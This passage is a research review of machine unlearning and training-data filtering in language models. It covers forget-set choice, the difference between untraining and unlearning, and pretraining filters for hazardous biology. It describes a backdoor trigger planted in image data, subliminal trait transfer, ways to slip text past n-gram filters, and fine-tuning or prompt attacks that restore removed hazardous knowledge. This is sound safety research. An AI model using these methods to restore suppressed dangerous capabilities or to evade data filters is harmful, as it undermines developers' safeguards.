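They describe their work as a conceptual replication: it tests the same finding without copying every step. It supports the result for exact deletion on a newer design and different data. It does not test the 1%, because they did not delete partial matches. Running ten experiments together could also have affected the result. Their check for such interference does not suit this experiment, so they searched the text inserted by the other experiments to make sure it contained none of the deleted passages.

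### Whether the deletion was merely incomplete

A sceptic could say that most of these passages stayed in the training data. If another page quotes the Sixth Amendment with one word split in two, the model still trained on the amendment and recites it for that reason. On this view, the deletion was careless, and proper removal would have stopped the model from reciting the text.

This is largely right about the 40%, and Liu and colleagues agree that many of the surviving texts were still in the training set under a looser definition of membership. So the figure doesn't show that models reproduce long texts they were never trained on in any form. But that doesn't mean the removal failed, because the forget set here consists of the exact copies, and the new model never trained on them. Removing those copies doesn't guarantee that the text stays out of the model's outputs. Someone who asks a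 developer to delete a document could easily assume it does, since the developer can truthfully report that every copy is gone.

The objection is much weaker against the 1%, because after the n = 5 filter the training data shared no run of five tokens with any memorized passage. The sceptic could still argue that a list reading "Article 1, Article 2" is in effect a copy of one reading "Problem 1, Problem 2". But that treats any text with the same pattern as the same text, and removing it would mean removing every numbered list in the dataset. It also makes the sceptic's claim impossible to test, because any text the model could still complete would count as text the developer had not yet removed.

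The 1% supports only a modest conclusion, though, because it consists of times tables and alphabets, which nobody would ask a developer to delete. Liu and colleagues found no passage that a model had produced without either similar text in its training data or a recognisable pattern to continue. These results suggest that if a developer deleted a paragraph of original writing and everything that partly matched it, retraining would very probably stop the model from producing it, at least in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Private details that follow a pattern, such as a phone number from a block of consecutive ones, are a likelier exception.

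The developer has to choose a definition of a match, and stricter definitions delete more training text. Going from n = 10 to n = 5 cut the survivors from 2.6% to 1.1% at 1.6 billion parameters, but it raised the share of training text deleted from 1.6% to 31%, a loss few developers would accept to stop a model from completing some lists. The 151,598 memorized passages contain up to 7 million 5-grams, many of them everyday phrases that occur all over the web.

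Even a small n does not guarantee that the text has gone. In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have trained on, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. Each was about 1,000 characters long. They made up to 2,000 altered copies of each text, designed to share no n-gram with the original for a chosen n, and gave existing models from the Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 families a little further training on them. The alterations differed in how well they worked:

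- **Cutting the text into chunks** and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed when the chunks were 25 tokens long. Some models succeeded with chunks of 100.
- **Replacing tokens with random ones** worked very well. Even when about half the tokens in each copy were random, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to complete the original word for word.
- **Switching letters between upper and lower case** was also generally effective. A phrase like "THIS Is A stRing" breaks into different tokens from the ordinary spelling, so a filter that compares tokens finds no overlap, although any reader can see that the words are the same.

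Larger models were generally better at recovering the original. These copies are artificial, since someone had to start from the full text to make them, and Liu and colleagues did not find natural data that had the same effect. But real web pages contain bad transcriptions and partial quotations, and a developer who relies on n-gram matching would miss some of them. The results also weaken the common inference that a model must have trained on a long passage if it can complete it word for word. The model almost certainly trained on that passage, something closely related, or a pattern that predicts it.

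### Mickey Mouse in openly licensed photographs

Developers can also select training data by its legal status instead of its wording. CommonCanvas, the image generator that can still draw Mickey Mouse, was trained on data selected this way. Bogen and colleagues treat it as a "gold-standard" model for removing unlicensed images of him. A filter that checks licences still lets through personal photographs of him, like those visitors take at Disney World, because they carry open licences.

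Like the near-duplicates in Liu and colleagues' data, these photographs got through a filter that worked as designed, and the model could still learn the unwanted content from them. This case is weaker evidence because Bogen and colleagues show only one generated picture and do not report how often the model produces a recognisable Mickey. There is also no matching model trained with the unlicensed images, so nobody can say how much leaving them out reduced the likeness. Whether such a picture infringes copyright is a separate legal question.

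Suppression is also harder to achieve here than in the text experiments. A retrained language model passed Liu and colleagues' test if it got even one of 25 tokens wrong. An image generator fails if it draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse in any pose or style, and it can learn what he looks like from photographs that look nothing like the excluded pictures. A developer could look for those photographs and delete them too, but would have to decide whether a costume, a balloon or a T-shirt in the background counts as Mickey Mouse.

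## A request to forget a book and the choice of what to delete

Liu and colleagues could delete passages because they already had a list of them. A publisher or songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a work usually has only the work itself. The developer then has to decide which training documents to put in the forget set, and the e-book or lyrics page is only the most obvious candidate. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this step, which they call forget set curation, in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. Every forget set they tried either left most of the recitation in place or also stopped the model from reciting works that nobody had complained about.

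### How far a song spreads through training data

Jha and colleagues use the term "corpus footprint" for all the documents and fragments that might help a model recite a work. They estimated footprints by searching training data for runs of words that also occur in the work. In one collection used to train the Olmo 3 language models, 94% of the words of *Never Gonna Give You Up* fell inside a matching run of at least five words, and 56% inside a run of at least 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, they found the song in a Python program, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming forum where someone had used it as filler text, and a food review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich.

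A footprint can form within weeks. Morgan Wallen released *Smile* on 31 December 2024, and a copy of the web from January 2025 already contained the whole song, with some runs of 50 words appearing at least 10,000 times. Part of a footprint can be older than the work. *Red Terror* by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so text collected before the song's release already contains about 20% of it in runs of seven words or more. A developer who wanted to delete everything that supports those lines would have to delete the poem too.

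These counts are rough because exact matching misses many near-copies. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from that document. Jha and colleagues found that models were often best at reciting the parts with the most matches, such as choruses, but they treat this as a clue rather than proof of cause.

### Choosing the data by search

To compare ways of choosing a forget set, Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called CleanSlate. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly out-of-copyright texts. They cut each work into overlapping passages, each with a 100-character prompt *x* and the 100 characters *z* that follow. The probability that a model continues the prompt exactly is the product of its probabilities for each token:

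$$p(z\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(z_t\mid x, z_{<t}).$$

A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001, meaning a user could expect to get the exact text about once in 1,000 tries. For a 20-token continuation, the model reaches that threshold if it assigns each correct token a probability of about 71%.

A request names 50 works that the model can partly recite. After treatment, the researchers count the passages from those works, and from all the others, that can still be extracted. They also ask 12,088 factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, because a model that no longer recites a book should still be able to discuss it.

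They chose the forget set in three ways:

- **Keyword search** ranks pieces of text by how well their words match the work and keeps the best 100. The researchers ran it on two collections of Olmo training data, one from the main stage of training and one from a later stage.
- **Exact-match search** finds the longest strings of characters that the work shares with the later-stage collection and takes some of the text around them.
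- **The test passages themselves.** This forget set consists of the very passages on which the researchers will test the model. It gives the treatment an unfair advantage, and Jha and colleagues use it to check the experiment, not as a practical method.

They then trained six models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using SimNPO, a method that makes the continuations in the forget set less probable. When the forget set came from the searches, the number of extractable passages fell on average by 20% to 22% in the requested works and by 23% to 26% in the others, compared with 99.4% and 86.3%, respectively, when it came from the test passages. After training on the test passages, Llama 3.1 8B could recite practically none of the 11,130 passages from works outside the request that it could recite before, and its score on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell by 37.6 percentage points.

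The same forget sets had very different effects with other training methods, which suggests that the searches did not cause the weak results. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself adjusted to make the unwanted tokens less likely. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random pattern. The table gives the average reduction in extractable passages for the three models tested with all three methods. The first figure in each cell is for the requested works and the second is for the others.

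| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, main-stage data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Keyword search, later-stage data | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact-match search | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| Test passages | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

A developer therefore can't judge a forget set without knowing which method will use it. UNDIAL with the test passages did the least damage elsewhere and left the average score on six general tests almost unchanged, but it too stopped most recitation of other works.

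Some of this collateral loss may come from the experimental design. To keep the models working, the researchers also trained them on ordinary text, but only from Wikipedia, so nothing in the training helped the models retain other songs. Adding some lyrics might have helped. The searches also produced much smaller forget sets, which meant fewer training steps. For the largest model, keyword search on the main-stage data found 2,737 passages, compared with 67,323 test passages.

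The experiment measures only suppression, because Jha and colleagues did not compare any treated model with one retrained without the "forget set". Four of the six models came from developers other than Olmo's, so the forget set may include documents that those models were never trained on.

### Untraining the examples or unlearning the concept

If the publisher wants removal instead, and the developer has found some of the relevant documents, the developer could aim to undo the effect of only those documents or of everything in the training data from which the model learned the book. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been calling both aims "unlearning" and should separate them. They call the first "untraining" and the second "unlearning".

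Let S be the documents the developer has found and S_full all the training examples that represent the unwanted concept or behaviour, so that S is part of S_full. Untraining aims to match A(D \ S), a model retrained without the documents found. Unlearning, in the narrower sense, aims to match A(D \ S_full), a model that never trained on any example of the concept. The developer still supplies only S, so an unlearning method has to generalize to the examples it doesn't receive. If S equals S_full, the two aims are the same.

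How much each aim changes the model depends on two quantities. One is Feldman's memorization score, the effect of an example on the model's answer to that same example. For example i, with input xᵢ and recorded answer yᵢ, it is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here *f* is a model trained with or without the example. The other quantity is cross-influence, which Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025. It measures the effect of example i on a different example j:

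$$\text{xinf}(i,j)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j].$$

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of simple shapes. The original model identifies all of them correctly, and the forget set consists of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because it can learn from the many circles that remain. It gets the star wrong because fewer other stars remain.

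In a made-up example, a model is right about one of the circles 99% of the time when the circle is in the training data and 98% of the time when it isn't, so the circle's memorization score is 0.01. If the figures for the star are 95% and 30%, its score is 0.65. If deleting the star also lowers accuracy on another star from 95% to 80%, the cross-influence is 0.15.

Unlearning the concept "circle or star" requires a reference model trained without circles or stars. In the researchers' illustration, that model gets every circle and star wrong and all other shapes right.

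Suppose the forget set contains only the two circles. Retraining without them gives almost the same model, so untraining requires no change. The original model already meets the standard, as a model trained with differential privacy does for a single record. Unlearning circles, by contrast, would require a large change, because the model has to go from recognising circles reliably to retaining no information about them.

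A song with a large footprint behaves like the circles, although its memorization scores can be misleading because each describes the effect of deleting a single document. For simplicity, suppose a model can recite a chorus if at least five training documents contain it, and 147 do. Deleting any one document leaves 146, so every document has a score of zero for the chorus, and a developer who checked them one by one would conclude that none of them mattered. Yet the model would lose the chorus if the developer deleted 143 of them, leaving four.

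Suppression differs from both untraining and unlearning. Jha and colleagues tested two models on *Drive*, a 2025 song by The Weeknd released too late for either model to have trained on it. Both gave high probabilities to exact continuations where the lyrics repeat almost word for word. Because the song was not in the training data, the reference for both aims is the original model, so untraining and unlearning would change nothing. A developer who had promised to suppress the lyrics would still have to stop the model from producing them.

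Unlearning can also remove more than the requester asked for. If S_full includes reviews, study guides and fan discussions of a book, the reference model would contain little information about the plot. CleanSlate penalizes that loss because the imagined requester wants the model to stop reciting the book but still be able to answer questions about it.

The developer must choose what S_full includes. Ten pages of a Harry Potter novel could stand for the novel, the series, the author's style or stories about wizards, and the pages alone don't show which one the developer means. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues argue that removal works on discrete pieces of data and cannot target a general idea such as "Spiderman", which a model forms by combining many sources. Triantafillou and colleagues accept a version of this limit by restricting their definition to concepts that correspond to a well-defined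 part of the training data, which excludes very general abilities such as detecting edges in images.

### When the developer has found only part of the data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the list of data to delete is incomplete. In their scenario, a developer discovers after training that someone has tampered with the data, but can identify only some of the altered examples.

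They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered 500 images, 1% of the training set, by turning a few pixels in the bottom right corner white and changing the label to the first category. A model trained on this data learns to put any picture with the white patch in that category. They then gave each removal method between 10% and 100% of the altered images and measured how often the treated model correctly classified new pictures with the patch.

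When the developer had found fewer than 80% of the altered images, retraining without those images brought no improvement. At 80%, 100 altered images remain among about 49,600, or 0.2% of the data, which is enough for the model to learn the patch. Methods designed to imitate retraining did badly for the same reason. In a second test, the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and the results of retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the mislabelled pictures. The share a developer has to find therefore depends on what the model learns from the bad data.

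One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, worked with a short list. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. With only 10% of the patched images, it undid the effect of the patch, although overall accuracy fell by about nine percentage points from 90.5%. It did nothing to undo the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters were extremely important to the patched images, so shrinking them could break the link between the patch and its label. No small group stood out for the confusion between cats and dogs, so shrinking a few parameters could not repair an error that many shared.

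This success counts as a failure by the standard of removal, because the treated model doesn't respond to the patch, while the reference model, retrained without the 50 known images, still does. The developer wants a model trained without any of the 500, which is unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense. They cite these experiments as evidence that methods built for untraining should not be expected to achieve unlearning as well.

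The 80% figure comes from one kind of tampering with small image classifiers, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for a song. But a developer who searches for copies of a song faces a similar problem. If the search finds most copies but misses some, a model retrained without the ones it found may still be able to reproduce the chorus.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even deleting every document that states a fact may not make a model forget it, because the model can infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Harry Potter. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still be able to infer it from Arthur Weasley being the father of both. The researchers call such a chain of facts a supporting path and try to break every one they can find.

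The method, DUMIC, first questions the model about related people to discover supporting paths. It also decodes the model's internal activity to find names that are absent from its answers. Another language model checks whether each path implies the target fact. Finally, DUMIC chooses which supporting facts to delete. Deleting all of them would do needless damage, since removing one fact is enough to break a path. DUMIC therefore weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path.

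Suppose the model has learned that Arthur is the father of Ron (0.9) and Ginny (0.7), and that Molly is the mother of Ron (0.8) and Ginny (0.85), where the numbers are invented weights for deleting each fact. Two paths connect Ron and Ginny, one through each parent. The solution with the lowest total weight deletes "Arthur is Ginny's father" and "Molly is Ron's mother", for a total of 1.5. Deleting all four facts would total 3.25.

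Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts in each of two models. Their forgetting score is 0 if the supporting paths are as strong as before and 1 if every path contains a fact that the model now gets wrong. They also measured how many of the model's answers about nearby, unrelated facts stayed the same. The table shows the results for one of five training methods, a form of negative preference optimization that includes ordinary training on other data to limit the damage.

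| Facts in the forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and the cheapest set | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

On both models and with all five training methods, deleting the minimum-cost set scored higher for forgetting than deleting the targets alone. The results depend on how many paths the search finds. On Gemma, the search kept 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference map the researchers built from the books. When they raised the number of target facts on Qwen from 50 to 200, DUMIC's average forgetting score fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

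The score measures whether the model still has the premises but not whether it would combine them, because it is based on multiple-choice questions about one supporting fact at a time. A user might therefore be unable to recover the target despite a low score, or might recover it despite a high score through a path the researchers never tested.

Removal doesn't require deleting the other facts that imply Ron and Ginny are siblings, because a model retrained without the sentences that call them siblings may also infer the relationship from their parents, Arthur and Molly. The developer has to delete those true statements about Arthur and Molly, which nobody asked the model to forget, only if the goal is to stop the model from stating the relationship at all.

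### Traits carried by data that never mention them

Experiments on subliminal learning show that training data can pass on a trait without any recognisable connection to it, so a search for related facts can miss data that need to be deleted. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). They started with a "teacher" model that favoured a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered them, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to favour the same animal, although the data never mentioned it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the team's format filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that the team also transmitted traits through computer code and written reasoning.

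Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student starting from the same initial parameters as the teacher. Under certain conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs then moves the student's parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. The researchers found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters, which suggested that a shared starting point might be essential.

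Later work found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, though it makes the effect far stronger. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small, 160-million-parameter models on number sequences. They counted a student as a clear case if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of runs were clear cases, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of runs were clear cases, with a median rise of 0.8 points. That is still many more than chance would produce, and one student gained 61.1 points. The paper's strongest results across different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary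 language.

A stricter content filter may not help much, because the signal can take several forms. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. These random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. In *A balloon effect* (2026), which tested a larger model, Qwen3-4B, fixing the number values that carried a trait did not reduce the transfer. A wider ban on features of the number sequences cut it to 26% of its original strength. Students also may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), they often picked up related preferences, such as a liking for a different colour.

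These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as for animals, trees and colours. They don't show that a student can learn to recite a book from a teacher's number sequences, and a long exact text contains far more information than a favourite animal. But if a trait does spread this way, a search for documents about it would find nothing to delete. A developer who had recorded which model generated each document could delete all of the teacher's output and retrain, without knowing which numbers carried the trait.

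## Models trained without texts on dangerous biology

A developer can also choose the forget set before training begins and leave it out of the training data, so there is never any influence to undo. This suits a whole topic better than a single song, because a filter can remove anything that looks relevant without tracing a particular work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with texts on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

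The study focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without the developer's filters and train further. Models trained without the hazardous texts withstood far more of this further training than models treated afterwards, but even models that had never seen the texts could use the information when a prompt supplied it.

### Filtering 550 billion tokens

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and question-and-answer text. To define the topic they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. It comes with 24,453 research papers on the same subjects. The filter worked like this:

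1. A large language model read about 15,000 of those papers and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searched every training document for the terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them.
3. The strict filter discarded all the other documents. The milder filter did the same in the first stage of training. In the second stage it passed them to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and discarded those to which the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of concerning the topic.

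The strict filter dropped 8.42% of the documents in the first stage. In the second stage, it dropped 9.36% and the milder filter dropped 4.96%. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens, so the models given filtered data trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

Even with the classifier in both stages, building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much arithmetic as training one model. The difference in processor time was smaller, since filtering used 80 Nvidia H100 processors for a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, and a training run used about 15,600. A developer needs to build and run the filter only once, however many models it trains on the filtered data.

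Training from scratch without the discarded documents removes their influence exactly, but the model could still learn the topic from documents the filter missed. On labelled test documents, the word list caught 98% of those on the hazardous subjects, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else, as might be expected from a list that included "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells".

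### What the filtered models knew

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two altered versions. The first removes every question that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, leaving 868 questions. The second hides the choices and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The table gives the share of correct answers, along with scores on MMLU (a broad exam in 57 subjects) and the average of four general tests that include MMLU.

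| Training data | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but beat guessing by nine or ten points when the choices were shown, about half the unfiltered model's margin. Some of that margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers added deliberately false papers on the hazardous subjects to the training data, hoping to confuse the model, and its scores often rose. The model couldn't have learned correct facts from false papers, so the researchers suspect that it had learned to spot plausible-sounding answers.

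Filtering barely reduced the models' ordinary knowledge. The model trained with the milder filter had a higher average score, but the gain comes almost entirely from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

The experiment favoured the filter in one respect, because the word list came from the same collection of papers as many of the test questions. The results are therefore weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge that the benchmark's designers left out. The models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full benchmark, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial developer's model.

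### Teaching the topic back

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the papers on hazardous subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small additions to the parameters so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the methods applied after training.

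The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on that topic did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The articles can't have taught the circuit-broken model the hazardous facts, so its parameters must have held them all along. Circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had much less of it to recover.

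Filtering's advantage varies a good deal between experiments. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) both compared it with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the forget set. Both papers measured how much fine-tuning a model needed before it could predict text on the topic as well as an unfiltered one.

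| Study | Parameters | Topic | What the filter removed | Fine-tuning withstood, relative to a method applied after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Whole documents | Over 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Whole articles | About 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Whole documents | 1.5 times |
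| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Individual tokens | 13 times |

The studies differ in topic, training data and measure of recovery, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the 1.5 is a reason not to treat tenfold resistance as a general property of filtering. A document filter doesn't remove medical sentences from pages about other topics, and Rathi and Radford's models could evidently learn from them.

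O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra. They expect finding good data to be the harder part, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That sum included writing the questions, though, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker who needed only the papers might spend much less.

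Filtering also seems to work better on factual knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it complied more readily when the prompt contained examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a filter can remove, while a tendency to be rude or helpful doesn't depend on particular facts and can emerge from almost any text.

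### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to catch medical sentences in pages about other things. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left the rest of the page in place. Their largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

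These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by discarding far more text, but this reduces the model's general performance somewhat, even though larger models can learn most of the ordinary material from what remains.

It isn't clear whether filtering errors matter more or less as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a roughly constant number of malicious documents can influence a model of any size, which would mean that larger training sets need more accurate filters. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend might reverse in models capable enough to learn from the few examples a filter misses.

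In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) train a model on all the text but control which parameters learn from which text. They then delete the parameters that hold the unwanted topic. After each batch, training computes a set of small shifts to the parameters, called the gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of these shifts according to a label on the text.

This can work even when the labels are incomplete. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues forced a language model to learn the word "California" through a single channel of its internal activity. They did this only for "California", but "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words also became associated with that channel, an effect they call absorption. If the parameters reserved for a topic also store what the model learns from unlabelled text on that topic, deleting them removes some of that knowledge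 too.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small group of parameters in every layer for the topic, written θ_forget, and call the rest θ_retain. Each piece of training text then falls into one of three groups:

- **Text labelled as on the topic** runs through the whole model, but the program sets the gradient for θ_retain to zero, so only θ_forget changes.
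- **Text labelled as off the topic** runs through the model with θ_forget set to zero. The model learns to handle this text without the reserved parameters.
- **Unlabelled text** trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

When training ends, the developer sets θ_forget to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to measure how much of it the remaining parameters learned. With 20% unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage into the remaining parameters shrank as the models grew, but the largest model had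 only 64 million parameters.

Their more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. A weak filter dropped only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table converts each model's prediction error into lost computation. A loss of 99% means the model did only as well as one trained on unfiltered data with 1% of the computation.

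| Subject of the test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% loss | 96% loss | 99% loss |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% loss | 67% loss | 38% loss |
| General knowledge | 10% gain | 15% gain | 5% loss |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the same amount of training covered fewer subjects. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it slightly reduced general knowledge. The researchers needed 92 million tokens of biology text to undo either masking or the strict filter by fine-tuning, and 13 million to undo RMU.

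Masking doesn't exactly meet the formal standard of removal. Labelled biology text never changes θ_retain directly, but it does change θ_forget. Unlabelled text then passes through both sets of parameters, so the labelled text can influence θ_retain indirectly, and some of that influence can remain after θ_forget is deleted. Nobody has compared the full range of models that masking might produce with the range that retraining might produce. Masking's advantage is that its effect can extend beyond the labelled examples towards everything on the topic, which is unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense. So far it has been tested only on small models and by prediction error, because models of this size are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities.

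### Putting the topic back through the prompt

A language model can learn from its prompt. If a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar game, the model can often play it without any change to its parameters. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that removal fails as a way of controlling what a model can do because of this ability, called in-context learning.

They write M for the original model, M̂ for the model after removal, and X̂ for the forbidden material. The danger is that a user can find a prompt for which

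$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}),$$

so that the treated model, with help from the prompt, gives much the same output as the original. A model that never trained on the material is the best that any removal method can achieve, and in-context learning works on that model too. Better removal therefore can't solve the problem, and the developer also needs controls on prompts and outputs.

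In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. The developer removes every trace of tigers. A user can still write "consider a big striped cat" and ask questions about it, because the model retains the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat". To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

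Shumailov and colleagues report no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers on the hazardous subjects, and asked each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, and adding it to a filtered model combined the two protections. No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

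How worrying this is depends on what information the user must already have. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so anyone who had it could have answered without the model. The test shows that a filtered model can still read about the subject, but not that it would make such a person more dangerous.

The argument is stronger when the user has only part of the information. In the tiger example, the user supplies a short description and the model fills in the rest from information about cats, size and stripes that the developer chose to keep. Removing a whole topic makes this harder than removing one concept, because the model no longer has the related facts to add. The test with the abstracts doesn't measure this case, because the prompt contained the whole answer.

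Giving a model a search tool weakens the assumption further, because the user doesn't need to have the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. Their reply is persuasive for a fact on the first page of results, but less so for a task that requires finding and combining dozens of technical papers, which a novice might not know to look for or be able to understand.

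The argument concerns limits on what a model can do, and Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy aside. If a hospital patient withdraws her record from the training data and a doctor later pastes it into a prompt, she has no grounds to complain about the removal.

Removal can make some controls on use easier to apply. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse other questions noticeably more often. The model trained after document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer running a filtered model on its own servers could also keep the hazardous material in a separate database and let only trusted users' prompts draw on it. Nobody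 can enforce such a restriction on a downloaded model.

### What developers disclose about their own filtering

Large AI companies say they filter their training data for harmful content. Shilov and colleagues cite 2025 documents covering OpenAI's deep research and gpt-oss, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers did at least basic safety filtering.

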